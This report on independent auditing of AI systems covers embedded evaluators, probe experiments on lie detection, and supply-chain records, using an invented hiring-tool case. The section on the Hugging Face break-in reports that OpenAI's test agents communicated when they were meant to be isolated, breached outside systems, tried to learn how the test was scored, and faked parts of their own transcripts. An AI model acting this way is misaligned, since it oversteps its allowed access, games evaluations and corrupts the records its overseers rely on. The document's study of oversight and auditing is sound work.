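In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outsiders access like that of employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had started to receive it. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The assessment reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster.

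METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low, but thinks the models may plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold by then. This disagreement is good evidence that an embedded evaluator can reach an independent conclusion, though outsiders have to take much of the main assessment on trust because of redactions.

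OpenAI's programme began later and is more restricted. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week visit starting in early December. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and can read selected internal tests and many transcripts. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined, but it may not publish results about internal-only models. Transluce says this access is not comparable to "employee-level" access.

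Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their developers' control. The team may explain publicly what limited its work.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors' scopes are very narrow and that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the arrangements, that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

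On the January scale, these arrangements seem to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. METR's access at Anthropic may be the closest to AAL-2, while Transluce's pilot is about as short as an AAL-1 audit but includes some documents typical of AAL-2. AAL-3 requires evaluators to have authority to examine any system they choose, and none of the published terms appears to give them this authority. AAL-3 therefore looks unlikely in early 2027, especially since OpenAI and Transluce plan a second, broader assessment for then.

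The main argument for embedding evaluators is that those who test only the finished model arrive too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a final version could have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the argument is sound for this incident, which happened during internal testing. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to stay continuously, publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and see whatever employees doing similar work can see. The developer would have to give reasons for any refusal.

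Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes two critics. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks evaluators who join the staff for Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise their new friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle, expects "cultural capture". But Chiodo also argues that auditors need access to people more than to documents, and it would be difficult to give them that access without some of the closeness he worries about.

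Embedding an evaluator in the company may also affect how the model behaves. Krywko reports a Transluce study in which models gave somewhat more cautious answers when the user appeared to be an AI company's employee. The effects were small on average, but an evaluator who works from a company account might see slightly better behaviour than the public does.

### How much access three audit tasks needed

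Goyal and colleagues measured how much an audit improves with access to the model. For each of three tasks, they trained a small neural network, called a "probe", to serve as the auditor. The probe uses some information from the model to estimate what the audit is meant to find.

Goyal and colleagues varied three resources: data, compute and access. They measured data by the number of queries or transcripts and compute by the size of the probe. For access, they started with the model's final answer, then added the raw score behind it (for language models, a summary of the word probabilities), then the hidden layers one by one, starting nearest the output. Hidden layers hold the numbers a network calculates on the way from input to output. They ran each combination 64 times and drew curves through the combinations that did equally well, to show how much of one resource could replace another.

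**Fairness.** The first task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, adjusting the training to produce a wide range of gaps. The probe then estimated each classifier's gap from between 4 and 100 queries. With moderately large probes, more queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while more access reduced it by only 1 to 3. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs contain the information needed to estimate it.

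The screening tool shows why the number of test cases matters. Suppose it passes 50% of men and 40% of women, and the auditor tests 100 randomly chosen applications from each group. The 95% margin of error on the ten-point gap is about 14 points, so the auditor could not rule out equal pass rates. Seeing the model's weights would not reduce this margin, but testing 1,000 applications from each group would reduce it to about 4 points.

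**Substituted answers.** In the second task, a dishonest developer receives a query but returns the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues built 1,500 more small classifiers for this task. To make each substitution hard to spot, they chose the most similar input that produced the opposite answer with about the same confidence.

They scored the probe by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen manipulated response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

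The AUROC doesn't measure the share of verdicts that are right, and a probe with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 responses are manipulated, and a probe catches 90 of them but also flags 5% of the 9,900 honest ones. It would raise 495 false alarms, so only about 15% of its alarms would be correct.

Given only the prediction, the probe stayed at about 0.50 regardless of how much data or compute it had. A yes or no contains no trace of which input produced it. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer is closest to the input, so it probably keeps details that later layers lose. More data helped up to about 100 queries per model.

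Goyal and colleagues expect many hidden layers to be harder for developers to fake than a single answer. But their simulated developer passed on real layers from the wrong input rather than trying to fake any. An auditor can avoid the problem by running a frozen copy of the tool on a machine the developer does not control.

**Lies.** The third task used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models judged whether statements were true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had such instructions and got wrong a statement that it otherwise got right. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the instructions. These are the average AUROCs:

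| Transcripts | Without hidden layers | With one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

On average, 100 transcripts with one hidden layer worked slightly better than 3,000 with none. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when it had 3,000 transcripts. With only the text of the replies, the AUROC varied widely by model, from 0.78 for Mistral to 0.91 for Gemma. Mistral was an exception to the general pattern, because deeper layers kept helping and enough data could make up for having no hidden layers.

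The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data, such as a model falsely denying that it knew something. With all the data and access available, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When a model lied by choosing a different answer under pressure, the probes did no better than chance on two of the models. Training on more transcripts generally made this worse, by 0.015 to 0.028 on average for probes with access to hidden layers. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to detect the instruction to lie, which is absent when a lie arises in another way.

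These experiments are good evidence that the right access depends on the claim, but the exact figures may not apply to real audits. The classifiers had only five inputs each, and "compute" meant the size of a small probe rather than thousands of hours of automated testing. The comparison charts also show the best of 64 runs on the test data, which makes the results look somewhat better than they are.

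### Stronger results from model internals

Other researchers have found more value in model internals. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained simple probes on one of the same models, the 70-billion-parameter Llama, and tested them on more realistic deception, such as concealing insider trading. The probes achieved AUROCs from 0.96 to 0.999, but the researchers still judged them too weak to be a robust defence.

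Goyal and colleagues also cite two less encouraging studies. One found that probes with access to a model's internals only weakly outperformed methods without that access. The other, which supplied the transcripts Goyal and colleagues used, found that existing lie detectors consistently fail on some kinds of lie, especially when the transcript alone does not reveal the lie. Probes can probably work very well on lies that resemble their training examples, but an auditor who reports an AUROC of 0.99 should also say which kinds of lie the score covers.

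The strongest case for deep access comes from an "auditing game" that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran in 2025. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

One failed team is weak evidence, and the game cannot separate the value of access to the weights from the value of access to the training data. Goyal and colleagues tested neither kind of access. The results may also differ because the probes were trained on labelled examples of what they had to detect, whereas the teams had to discover a problem that nobody had described. Deep access is probably much more useful for open-ended searches like the teams' than it was in the three measured tasks.

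### Why companies resist wide access

Companies have some good reasons to refuse deep access. A leading model's weights and training methods are very valuable, and an auditor who works for several developers could carry ideas from one to another. Even ordinary queries carry some risk. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used queries to extract training data, copy a model's abilities or find ways around its safeguards.

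Privacy is another reason to limit access, since training data and logs may contain personal information that the company cannot legally share freely. Each extra person or device with access also gives thieves another way in, and export controls may prevent foreign auditors from seeing certain information. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators may uncover something embarrassing or unlawful, that the law may later compel its disclosure, and that assessments take up staff time. These last concerns are understandable but much weaker reasons to keep an auditor out.

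Most of the proposed solutions come from other industries. In company mergers, for example, a "clean team" studies the other side's secrets in a restricted environment and takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes similar arrangements for AI, in which auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices and sign confidentiality agreements with penalties for leaks. Different auditors can also examine different parts, so that none learns everything. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising visitors, limiting what they take away, and making them wait before working for a competitor.

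Protection should cover the auditor's tests as well as the developer's secrets, because a developer that can see the tests can train its next model to pass them. OpenMined, a privacy technology group, has worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on evaluations inside protected hardware, meant to keep each side's secrets from the other. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, they had tried this only on small systems not in commercial use.

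Secure access protects secrets during the audit, but the auditor must still publish findings, which could reveal them. Charnock and colleagues propose giving the developer a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and disclose any redaction that affects the conclusions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said the company could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. In Krywko's article, Edwards answers that redactions will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

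In its November assessment, METR disclosed the redactions and stated its conclusions freely, but most of its best evidence stayed secret. Deep access may often involve this trade-off, because the evidence only an insider can see is also what a company most wants to keep from competitors. An auditor with shallower access may be able to publish almost everything, so other people can check the work. This is a considerable advantage when the system's outputs are enough to settle the claim being audited.

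### An access level for the screening tool

The applicant's auditor can settle most of her complaint from outputs and logs, and so needs to run many queries and see some internals, but not the model's weights, hidden layers or training data. On the usual scale, this is grey-box access. A full AAL-1 audit would be disproportionate because it could cost $300,000 or more and would mostly test for dangers unrelated to hiring.

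The auditor should ask for a frozen copy of version 5 with its original instructions and settings, and for permission to run it as often as needed. A limit of 200 queries would leave the 14-point margin of error calculated above. The auditor should rerun the quarter's 12,000 applications, then remove the career break from every application that mentions one and run those again.

An auditor needs the raw scores as well as the outcomes. If a system takes ten points off every candidate with a career break, a strong candidate may fall from 70 to 60 and still clear the pass mark of 45. That would look like equal treatment to an auditor who saw only passes and failures.

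The auditor should also read the instructions the software firm gave the model. If they include a rule to deduct ten points for a break, the auditor can find out in a few minutes why the scores differ, whereas queries alone would show only that they do. Interviews with recruiters are the best chance of learning about anything that left no record, such as a manager's phone call to the team.

To avoid the four errors of scope, the agreement should cover:

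- every version of the tool that was live during the quarter, including any special versions for particular jobs
- the settings in force on each day, with a new test if the auditor's conclusion is to cover later versions
- the whole route from the uploaded CV to the recruiter's decision
- everyone who could edit the instructions, pass marks or logs

The confidentiality problems are manageable here. The applications can stay on the employer's machines, and the auditor can take away scores without names. The software firm can show the auditor its instructions under a confidentiality agreement. It should not be able to see which applications the auditor has altered. Several companies would have to agree to these terms, because no one company controls everything the auditor needs.

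The auditor should be able to ask for more access if the first tests leave something unexplained. If career breaks lowered scores but nothing in the instructions or settings explained why, the auditor would next examine the past hiring decisions on which the software firm trained the tool. Access to the developer's weights and training data would make sense only for a different kind of complaint, such as a claim that someone had deliberately trained the model to conceal a preference.

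## Combining evidence held by several organisations

The auditor of the screening tool needs records from four organisations, each of which can see little of what the others do. The employer has a contract with the software firm, which has separate contracts with the developer and the cloud company. The applicant has no contract with any of them. Before asking for records, the auditor should work out which records each organisation holds and which claims need records from more than one of them.

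### Who holds what

In the invented case, the four organisations might hold the following evidence.

| Organisation | What it holds | What limits disclosure | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Model weights, training-data manifests, its own tests, the dates each model version was in service | Trade secrets, personal data in the training set | Who the applicants are, the pass mark, what happened after scoring |
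| Software firm | Instructions to the model, tool versions, scores, its bias test | Other customers' data, confidentiality terms with the developer | How the developer trained the model, whether a recruiter opened a file |
| Cloud company | Which software ran on which machine and when, hardware attestations | Security, its contract with the software firm | What any score meant or what anyone did with it |
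| Employer | Applications, pass mark, recruiters' actions, rejections, complaints | Other applicants' privacy, legal advice about the complaint | The instructions, changes to the model |

Most of these limits still allow useful disclosure. The software firm's log might mix this employer's applicants with those of other customers, so the firm could give the auditor an extract but not the whole log. The developer could confirm when it served each version of its model without revealing anything valuable.

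Those dates matter because a company that offers a model as an online service can change it without its customers' agreement, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out. They cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. The software firm's log could correctly record version 5 of the tool for the whole quarter even if the developer had changed the underlying model halfway through.

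### Claims that no single audit can reach

The next table shows whose evidence an auditor would need to test some of the claims in the applicant's case.

| Claim | Developer | Software firm | Cloud company | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A recruiter opened her file before the rejection | | | | Yes |
| The instructions told the model to deduct points for career breaks | | Yes | | |
| The tool passed women at no less than 80% of the men's rate at this employer | | Yes | | Yes |
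| The model was the same one the software firm had tested for bias | Yes | Yes | | |
| The tested version was running when the tool scored her | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Her career break caused the rejection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An audit of one organisation can settle only the first two claims. To check the pass rates, the auditor needs data from both the software firm, which has the scores but may not know applicants' sex, and the employer, which knows who got through but may not have kept the scores. To test whether the career break caused the rejection, the auditor needs the application from the employer, the instructions from the software firm, the right model from the developer, and the cloud company's record of what was running.

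Separate audits may not fill these gaps. One auditor might confirm that version 5 passed its bias test, and another might confirm that the cloud company ran a software package with a particular hash that day. Both reports could be accurate, but unless someone shows that the package was version 5, nobody knows whether the tested tool scored the applicant.

Auditors have had little practice at connecting such evidence. For *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), Davis, Martin and Moon screened 4,259 documents for AI audits that examine how the parts of a system work together, and found 58. About two-thirds of those proposed an audit method instead of applying an existing one, and only seven concerned hiring. Their searches ended in November 2024. They also cite an earlier count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% the full system.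 In aerospace, by contrast, auditors must test for a fault at the level where it could arise, so they must test the whole system for system-level faults.

### How many decisions leave a complete trail

Suppose each of the four organisations keeps records of 90% of decisions. A decision has a complete trail only if all four recorded it, so the auditor can reconstruct at most 90% of decisions, and fewer if the organisations' records are missing different ones.

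If four organisations each hold records for 90% of decisions, the share of decisions with complete trails depends on how the gaps overlap. It is 90% if all four are missing the same decisions, 60% if no gaps overlap, and 0.9^4, or about 66%, if the gaps are independent. If a claim needs records from n organisations and each covers a share c of decisions, the share with complete trails is between 1 − n(1 − c) and c, with a lower limit of zero if the first figure is negative. With independent gaps, it is c^n.

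| Organisations whose records the claim needs | Gaps never overlap | Gaps are independent | Gaps coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 80% | 81% | 90% |
| 3 | 70% | 73% | 90% |
| 4 | 60% | 66% | 90% |

Of the quarter's 12,000 applications, between 7,200 and 10,800 would have complete trails from all four organisations, or about 7,900 if the gaps were independent. To guarantee complete trails for 90% of decisions regardless of how the gaps overlapped, each organisation would have to record 97.5% of them.

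Gaps in real records are unlikely to be independent. An outage at the cloud company might stop all four organisations from recording anything, which pushes the result towards 90%. Different deletion schedules push it towards 60%, because the employer might delete January's records while the software firm deletes March's.

The missing decisions may also be unusual ones. Software often loses log entries while engineers install a new version, which is also when two similar applicants are most likely to get different treatment. The auditor should therefore ask how many decisions are missing and which ones.

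### Shared identifiers and clocks

A complete set of records is of little use if nobody can tell which ones relate to the same decision. The employer might file the applicant under A-20817, the software firm under candidate 312 for job 7, and the cloud company and the developer under two unrelated request numbers. If nothing links these identifiers, all four could keep every record for ten years and still be unable to reconstruct the decision.

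Partial matching also reduces the number of complete trails. Connecting four sets of records takes three joins: employer to software firm, software firm to cloud company, and software firm to developer. If each join works for 95% of decisions, independently of the others and of the gaps, the share of complete trails falls from 66% to about 56%.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes shared identifiers and event schemas (agreed formats for recording each kind of event). Companies in a supply chain could adopt them to build a common history within the limits of their contracts and privacy duties. In the applicant's case, the employer could give each application a random number, and the other three could copy that number into their logs. Only the employer would keep the list connecting numbers to names, so the developer would not learn who had applied.

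Identifiers also have to be specific enough. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns about AI agents that act through an account shared by several people, because nobody can work out afterwards who authorised an action. The screening tool could have a similar problem if the software firm sends every customer's applications through one account, because the developer's log would then show 200 employers' requests as if they came from a single employer.

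Without a shared identifier, an auditor may try to match records by time, which works only if the organisations' clocks agree. Suppose the developer replaced its model at 14:00:00, and the employer's log shows the applicant's score at 14:00:20. The new model appears to have scored her, but if the employer's clock was 45 seconds fast, the old model scored her at 13:59:35.

Matching records by time is harder in busy periods. If 300 applications arrive in the last hour before a deadline, they are 12 seconds apart on average. An auditor who allows for an error of 30 seconds either way would find about five applications that could match the developer's record. Standard software can easily prevent this problem by keeping clocks within a fraction of a second of a common reference, but it may be impossible to fix nine months later.

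### Effects that cascade through the supply chain

Even a full set of matching records may not show that any single organisation was at fault. As the previous section showed, parts that pass their own tests can fail in combination, and this can also happen when different organisations own the parts. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026), call the accumulation of such interactions a "cascade". They distinguish a component cascade, in which the effects of technical parts build on each other, from a stakeholder cascade, in which different organisations control those parts and none can see them all.

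One example is a company's mental health chatbot. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the case as a crisis. A language model then writes a response to the crisis. Each part works roughly as its makers intended, but the company ends up with a formal report about what may have been a moment of ordinary stress.

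According to Neumann and Singh, a component can change the result by adding information, altering how the model processes it, applying a user's settings, blocking something, or changing the format of the answer. These changes can reinforce or cancel each other, and some happen only under certain conditions. Public weights do not solve the problem, because the software around the model may still be closed.

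The paper makes a conceptual argument, supported by a short survey of published audits of language models, and reports no experiment. The survey found that auditors mostly test either the underlying model and its individual components or the finished application from outside. Audits of models and components miss effects that arise only in combination, while audits of applications may detect a harm but be unable to trace its source. The paper explains this gap convincingly, but Neumann and Singh do not measure how often cascades cause harm or whether audits designed to find them would do better.

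The applicant's rejection could easily result from a cascade of choices by different organisations. Suppose her CV explains a gap as parental leave, but the software that reads CVs keeps only the dates. The software firm has instructed the model to be cautious about unexplained gaps. The developer then updates the model to follow instructions more closely, and her score drops to 41, below the pass mark of 45 that the employer set when scores were generally higher. Each organisation could defend its own choice, but together the choices cause a qualified woman to be rejected because she took parental leave.

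An auditor with access to all the parts of a hiring system could restore the earlier version of each and rerun a rejected application. Four parts (the CV reader, the instructions, the model and the pass mark) with two versions each give 16 combinations. If restoring each part on its own would have let the applicant through, the rejection depended on all four, and blaming only one would be arbitrary.

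*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* uses the term "diffuse causation" for harm that emerges from many individually reasonable actions. The paper distinguishes this from cases where the record is missing, or is complete but the decisive step is hard to find. Better record-keeping helps in those cases, but diffuse causation has no decisive step to find. The paper therefore recommends assigning responsibility to particular roles in advance. In the applicant's case, the contracts could make the employer answerable to her whatever the cause, and divide the cost of repairs among the companies.

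An audit of the finished tool would be enough to show that the applicant was rejected because of her parental leave. Tracing the fault through the tool's components matters mainly for correcting it, because the employer cannot fix the CV reader and the software firm cannot change the model.

### Missing history upstream

The supply chain also extends back beyond developers, who often train models on datasets that other people assembled. An auditor who wants to know where the training data came from may therefore depend on a description that a third party wrote years ago.

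In *The Operationalization Gap*, Sivizaca Conde, Rößler-von Saß and colleagues (2026) examined 29,000 dataset descriptions on two open repositories, Hugging Face and Zenodo. They checked whether each description stated who is responsible for the dataset, stated where the data came from, and included a "traceability anchor", meaning something that lets a reader trace it. They labelled some descriptions by hand, trained software to classify the rest, and had people review selected cases. They counted how many descriptions contained a complete chain of all three.

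Individual pieces of information sometimes appeared, but complete chains were extremely rare. This is the joint coverage problem again, since a chain is complete only if every piece is present. On Hugging Face, datasets used to train models had better descriptions than others, but few of them had complete chains. Completeness was more closely related to how much attention a dataset got on the platform than to its use in other models, so an obscure dataset inside an important model may well be poorly described.

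The study covers public descriptions, and a dataset's creators may know more than they published. But an auditor usually can't interview them, and the developer may never have asked them what they know. The results suggest that developers who rely on voluntary documentation often won't be able to complete their own training-data manifests.

### Information duties in the EU AI Act

Two articles of the EU AI Act require companies in a supply chain to share information. Article 53, which has applied since August 2025, requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on a model enough documentation to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties. The documentation must include the permitted uses, the form of inputs and outputs, the technical requirements for integration, and some information about the type and origin of the training data.

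This documentation helps the software firm choose and test a model, but helps much less with a complaint. It describes the model in general, so it need not include anything about what happened on the day of the rejection. The duty to provide it is owed to companies that build AI systems, so an employer that only uses the tool would normally have to ask the software firm. The duty also allows for trade secrets and exempts many open-source models unless they pose systemic risk.

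Article 25 is closer to what an auditor needs. It requires the provider of a high-risk system, here the software firm, to have a written agreement with the companies that supply its components and services. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the law. An auditor could ask to see the agreement and check whether it covers logs, version dates and help with complaints.

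But the duties in Article 25 are among those postponed for high-risk systems, and the article leaves the details of the agreement to negotiation. The agreement has to help the software firm comply, but that may not help an outside auditor investigate a single decision. A small software firm may also have to accept a large developer's standard terms.

Under Article 25, an employer that puts its own name on the tool, or substantially modifies it, may also take on the provider's duties. Davis and colleagues cite legal research that finds it unclear how large a company's changes must be for this to happen. If the employer had rewritten the tool's instructions, it and the software firm might each say the other was the provider, and perhaps neither would have kept the records required of a provider.

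National authorities have stronger powers than private auditors, including access to the documentation and the training and testing data of high-risk systems. But they can only collect records that exist, and they would have the same trouble matching them.

### Audit rights in contracts

An employer can ask for more than the law requires by putting an audit right in its contract with the software firm, but the contract binds only those two companies. The audit right extends to the developer and the cloud company only if the software firm obtains similar promises from them through a flow-down clause.

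EU data protection law already requires something like this. A company that processes personal data on another's behalf must allow audits and inspections, and must impose the same data protection obligations on its subcontractors. If the developer and the cloud company handle job applications for the software firm, the employer may have some audit rights over all three. However, these rights concern whether the companies protect personal data, and are poorly suited to finding out whether a model gives applicants lower scores for career breaks.

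Since January 2025, EU law has required financial firms to include broad rights of access, inspection and audit in contracts for computing services that support critical functions. No equivalent law covers employers that buy hiring software, so they have to bargain for these rights themselves.

Customers of AI developers may have little bargaining power. Davis and colleagues describe how Anthropic revoked access to Claude without warning for Belo, an Argentine financial technology company. More than 60 accounts lost service, and the company could appeal only through an online form. A company in that position would probably struggle to negotiate an inspection of the developer's records, though one anecdote does not show how developers treat customers in general.

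Large suppliers also prefer to give every customer the same audit report rather than let each customer send its own auditor. This is partly reasonable, because a cloud company with thousands of customers can't host thousands of inspections, and each visit could expose other customers' data.

Even a well-drafted right to inspect logs is of little use if the supplier has already deleted them, so the contract should also require each company to suspend deletion within a few days of a complaint and to ask its own suppliers to do the same. The audit right should continue after the contract ends. Otherwise, an employer that replaced the tool before the applicant complained might no longer have access to the evidence.

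### Service-organisation reports and their subcontractors

The shared report that suppliers offer is often a System and Organization Controls (SOC) report, a type developed by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant examines a service company's controls over matters such as security, availability and confidentiality. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year.

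The software firm depends on the cloud company, so its report has to deal with controls that the cloud company operates. Under the inclusive method, the report describes the cloud company's relevant controls and the accountant tests them. Under the carve-out method, the report names the services the cloud company provides but excludes its controls from the description and the testing. The report instead lists the controls that the software firm assumes the cloud company has.

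The inclusive method is more useful to the applicant's auditor because one accountant has looked at both sides of the connection. But the cloud company has to let the accountant in and provide a written statement about its own controls. A large cloud company has little reason to do this for one small customer, especially if it already publishes its own SOC report, so carve-outs are much more common.

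A reader of a carve-out report also has to get the subcontractor's report and check that the two reports' assumptions are consistent. For example, the software firm might assume in its report that the cloud company synchronises all the clocks, while the cloud company assumes in its own that customers set the clocks on the machines they rent. Both companies could then get clean reports even though nobody was setting the clocks.

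The reports can also cover different periods. If the software firm's report runs from January to December and the cloud company's from October to September, the reader needs two of the cloud company's reports to cover the year. The developer may be another carve-out, with a report that covers a third period.

Whichever method a company chooses, a SOC report is about controls. It can support a claim that the software firm restricted access to its logs all year, which gives an auditor some reason to trust an entry. It does not show that a particular entry is correct or that the tool was fair.

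### The Hugging Face break-in

Duties, contracts and SOC reports all depend on companies knowing that they are part of the same chain. In July 2026, two companies did not at first know that they held evidence about the same incident.

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions and could use the log to reconstruct the timeline and identify which credentials the intruder had touched, but it did not know which model was used in the attack.

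Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, were responsible. It had been testing their hacking abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI connected its test to the break-in only when it contacted Hugging Face about credentials exposed during its own investigation. The credentials seem to have served as an accidental shared identifier.

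OpenAI then invited outside investigators. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the six-day assessment mentioned in the previous section. Two of the three investigators worked for METR, and the third was a Redwood Research employee contracted to METR. They made three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

| Organisation | Evidence it held | What it lacked |
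|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | A log of the intruder's actions, knowledge of the damage to its own systems | Which model was responsible, and why it acted |
| OpenAI | The models, transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, messages between agents | At first, the knowledge that its test was connected to the break-in |
| METR | About 1,300 transcripts, more than 70,000 messages and files, conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | Use of the main model, direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure |

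The seven agreed questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the nature of the test contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and how good the company's own investigation and planned repairs were. Hugging Face's customers would probably have cared most about the extent of the breach.

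OpenAI could redact any non-public information, although METR could describe the scope and terms in general. The two worked together on wording to show where OpenAI had removed something. METR also stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. OpenAI allowed only 30 direct excerpts from the models' raw reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. Readers know roughly where material is missing, but they cannot check it.

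Within these limits, METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated when OpenAI meant to keep them isolated, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the attacking agents were copies of the unreleased model. METR also concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, whereas OpenAI's July announcement had described them as seeking the solutions. Hugging Face could not have determined the agents' aim from its log, which did not contain their reasoning.

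Hugging Face reported cutting off the intruder's access on 13 July, and METR found in OpenAI's transcripts that the agents lost access at that time. This agreement is good evidence because the companies made their records separately. But METR's two main sources both came from OpenAI, so most of its other findings had no comparable check.

METR also faced the same problems with coverage and timing that the applicant's auditor would face. For the first two visits, it had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR noted that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI supplied a much broader set for the third visit. The transcripts did not give times for individual actions, so METR reconstructed the times and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

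The investigators then checked the transcripts against the agents' messages. They picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this, they estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. They were less certain that the transcripts were unaltered. Agents had faked small parts of about 7% of them, apparently as experiments, and METR could not rule out more subtle changes.

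The Decoder reports that, for a thorough inquiry, METR would want to run all the models involved, see complete transcripts or environments, interview staff and search the training data. METR got the interviews and most of the relevant transcripts, but it could not run the main model, which OpenAI had withdrawn even from its own researchers. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so it could explain much of what the agents did but not why training had produced models that would do it.

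Combining the evidence was possible largely because both companies cooperated. Goyal and colleagues report that the incident did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53, which defines critical safety incidents narrowly. An employer facing a discrimination claim may be less forthcoming than OpenAI was, and the software firm may worry that sharing its records will make it a defendant too.

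The applicant's auditor can still use METR's sampling method by taking 100 of the employer's rejection emails at random and looking for each one in the software firm's log. If 92 are there, the log covers about 92% of rejections, with a margin of error of about five points. The auditor should then take 100 scores from the log and look for the matching decisions at the employer. That could expose a problem the first check would miss, such as a recruiter who scored the same person twice and used the lower result.

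## Choosing an auditor and testing its independence

Once the four organisations have agreed to share their records, someone has to examine them. The employer has in mind the firm that wrote last year's bias report on the screening tool. The firm would charge £40,000 for an audit, and it earns £600,000 a year advising the employer on recruitment (all figures are invented). It knows the tool well and could start on Monday, but the applicant would have good reason to object.

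### What to check before hiring

Whoever appoints and pays an auditor can usually decline to hire it again. In this example, an unfavourable opinion would put at risk consulting income worth 15 times the audit fee. The firm may be honest, but the applicant cannot tell whether a favourable opinion is honest or protects the consulting contract. The employer should therefore ask each candidate auditor what else it sells to any of the four organisations, and whether any of its fee depends on the audit's result.

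An auditor's past work can be a problem even when no money is at stake. Desai (2026) warns in *Schellman CEO* that a firm's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it helped design the controls it is reviewing.

Who sets the scope also matters. An employer that expects bad results for warehouse jobs could ask the auditor to look only at office jobs. The auditor should be free to widen the scope and should report anything it asked to see but did not get.

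The contract should specify who may publish the opinion before anyone knows the result. Some employers in New York paid for bias audits and then kept them private. In the applicant's case, the employer could keep the right to correct factual errors and remove other applicants' details, but the applicant should get the opinion whatever it concludes.

Auditors also need two kinds of skill. Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine controls and evidence. The employer probably needs a team with both, because a data scientist might rerun the 12,000 applications correctly but never ask whether someone had edited the log, while an accountant might check the log but not realise that the model can give the same application different scores. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants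 and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents, recently announced a service that combines a SOC 2 examination with quarterly technical tests.

### What an ISO certificate covers

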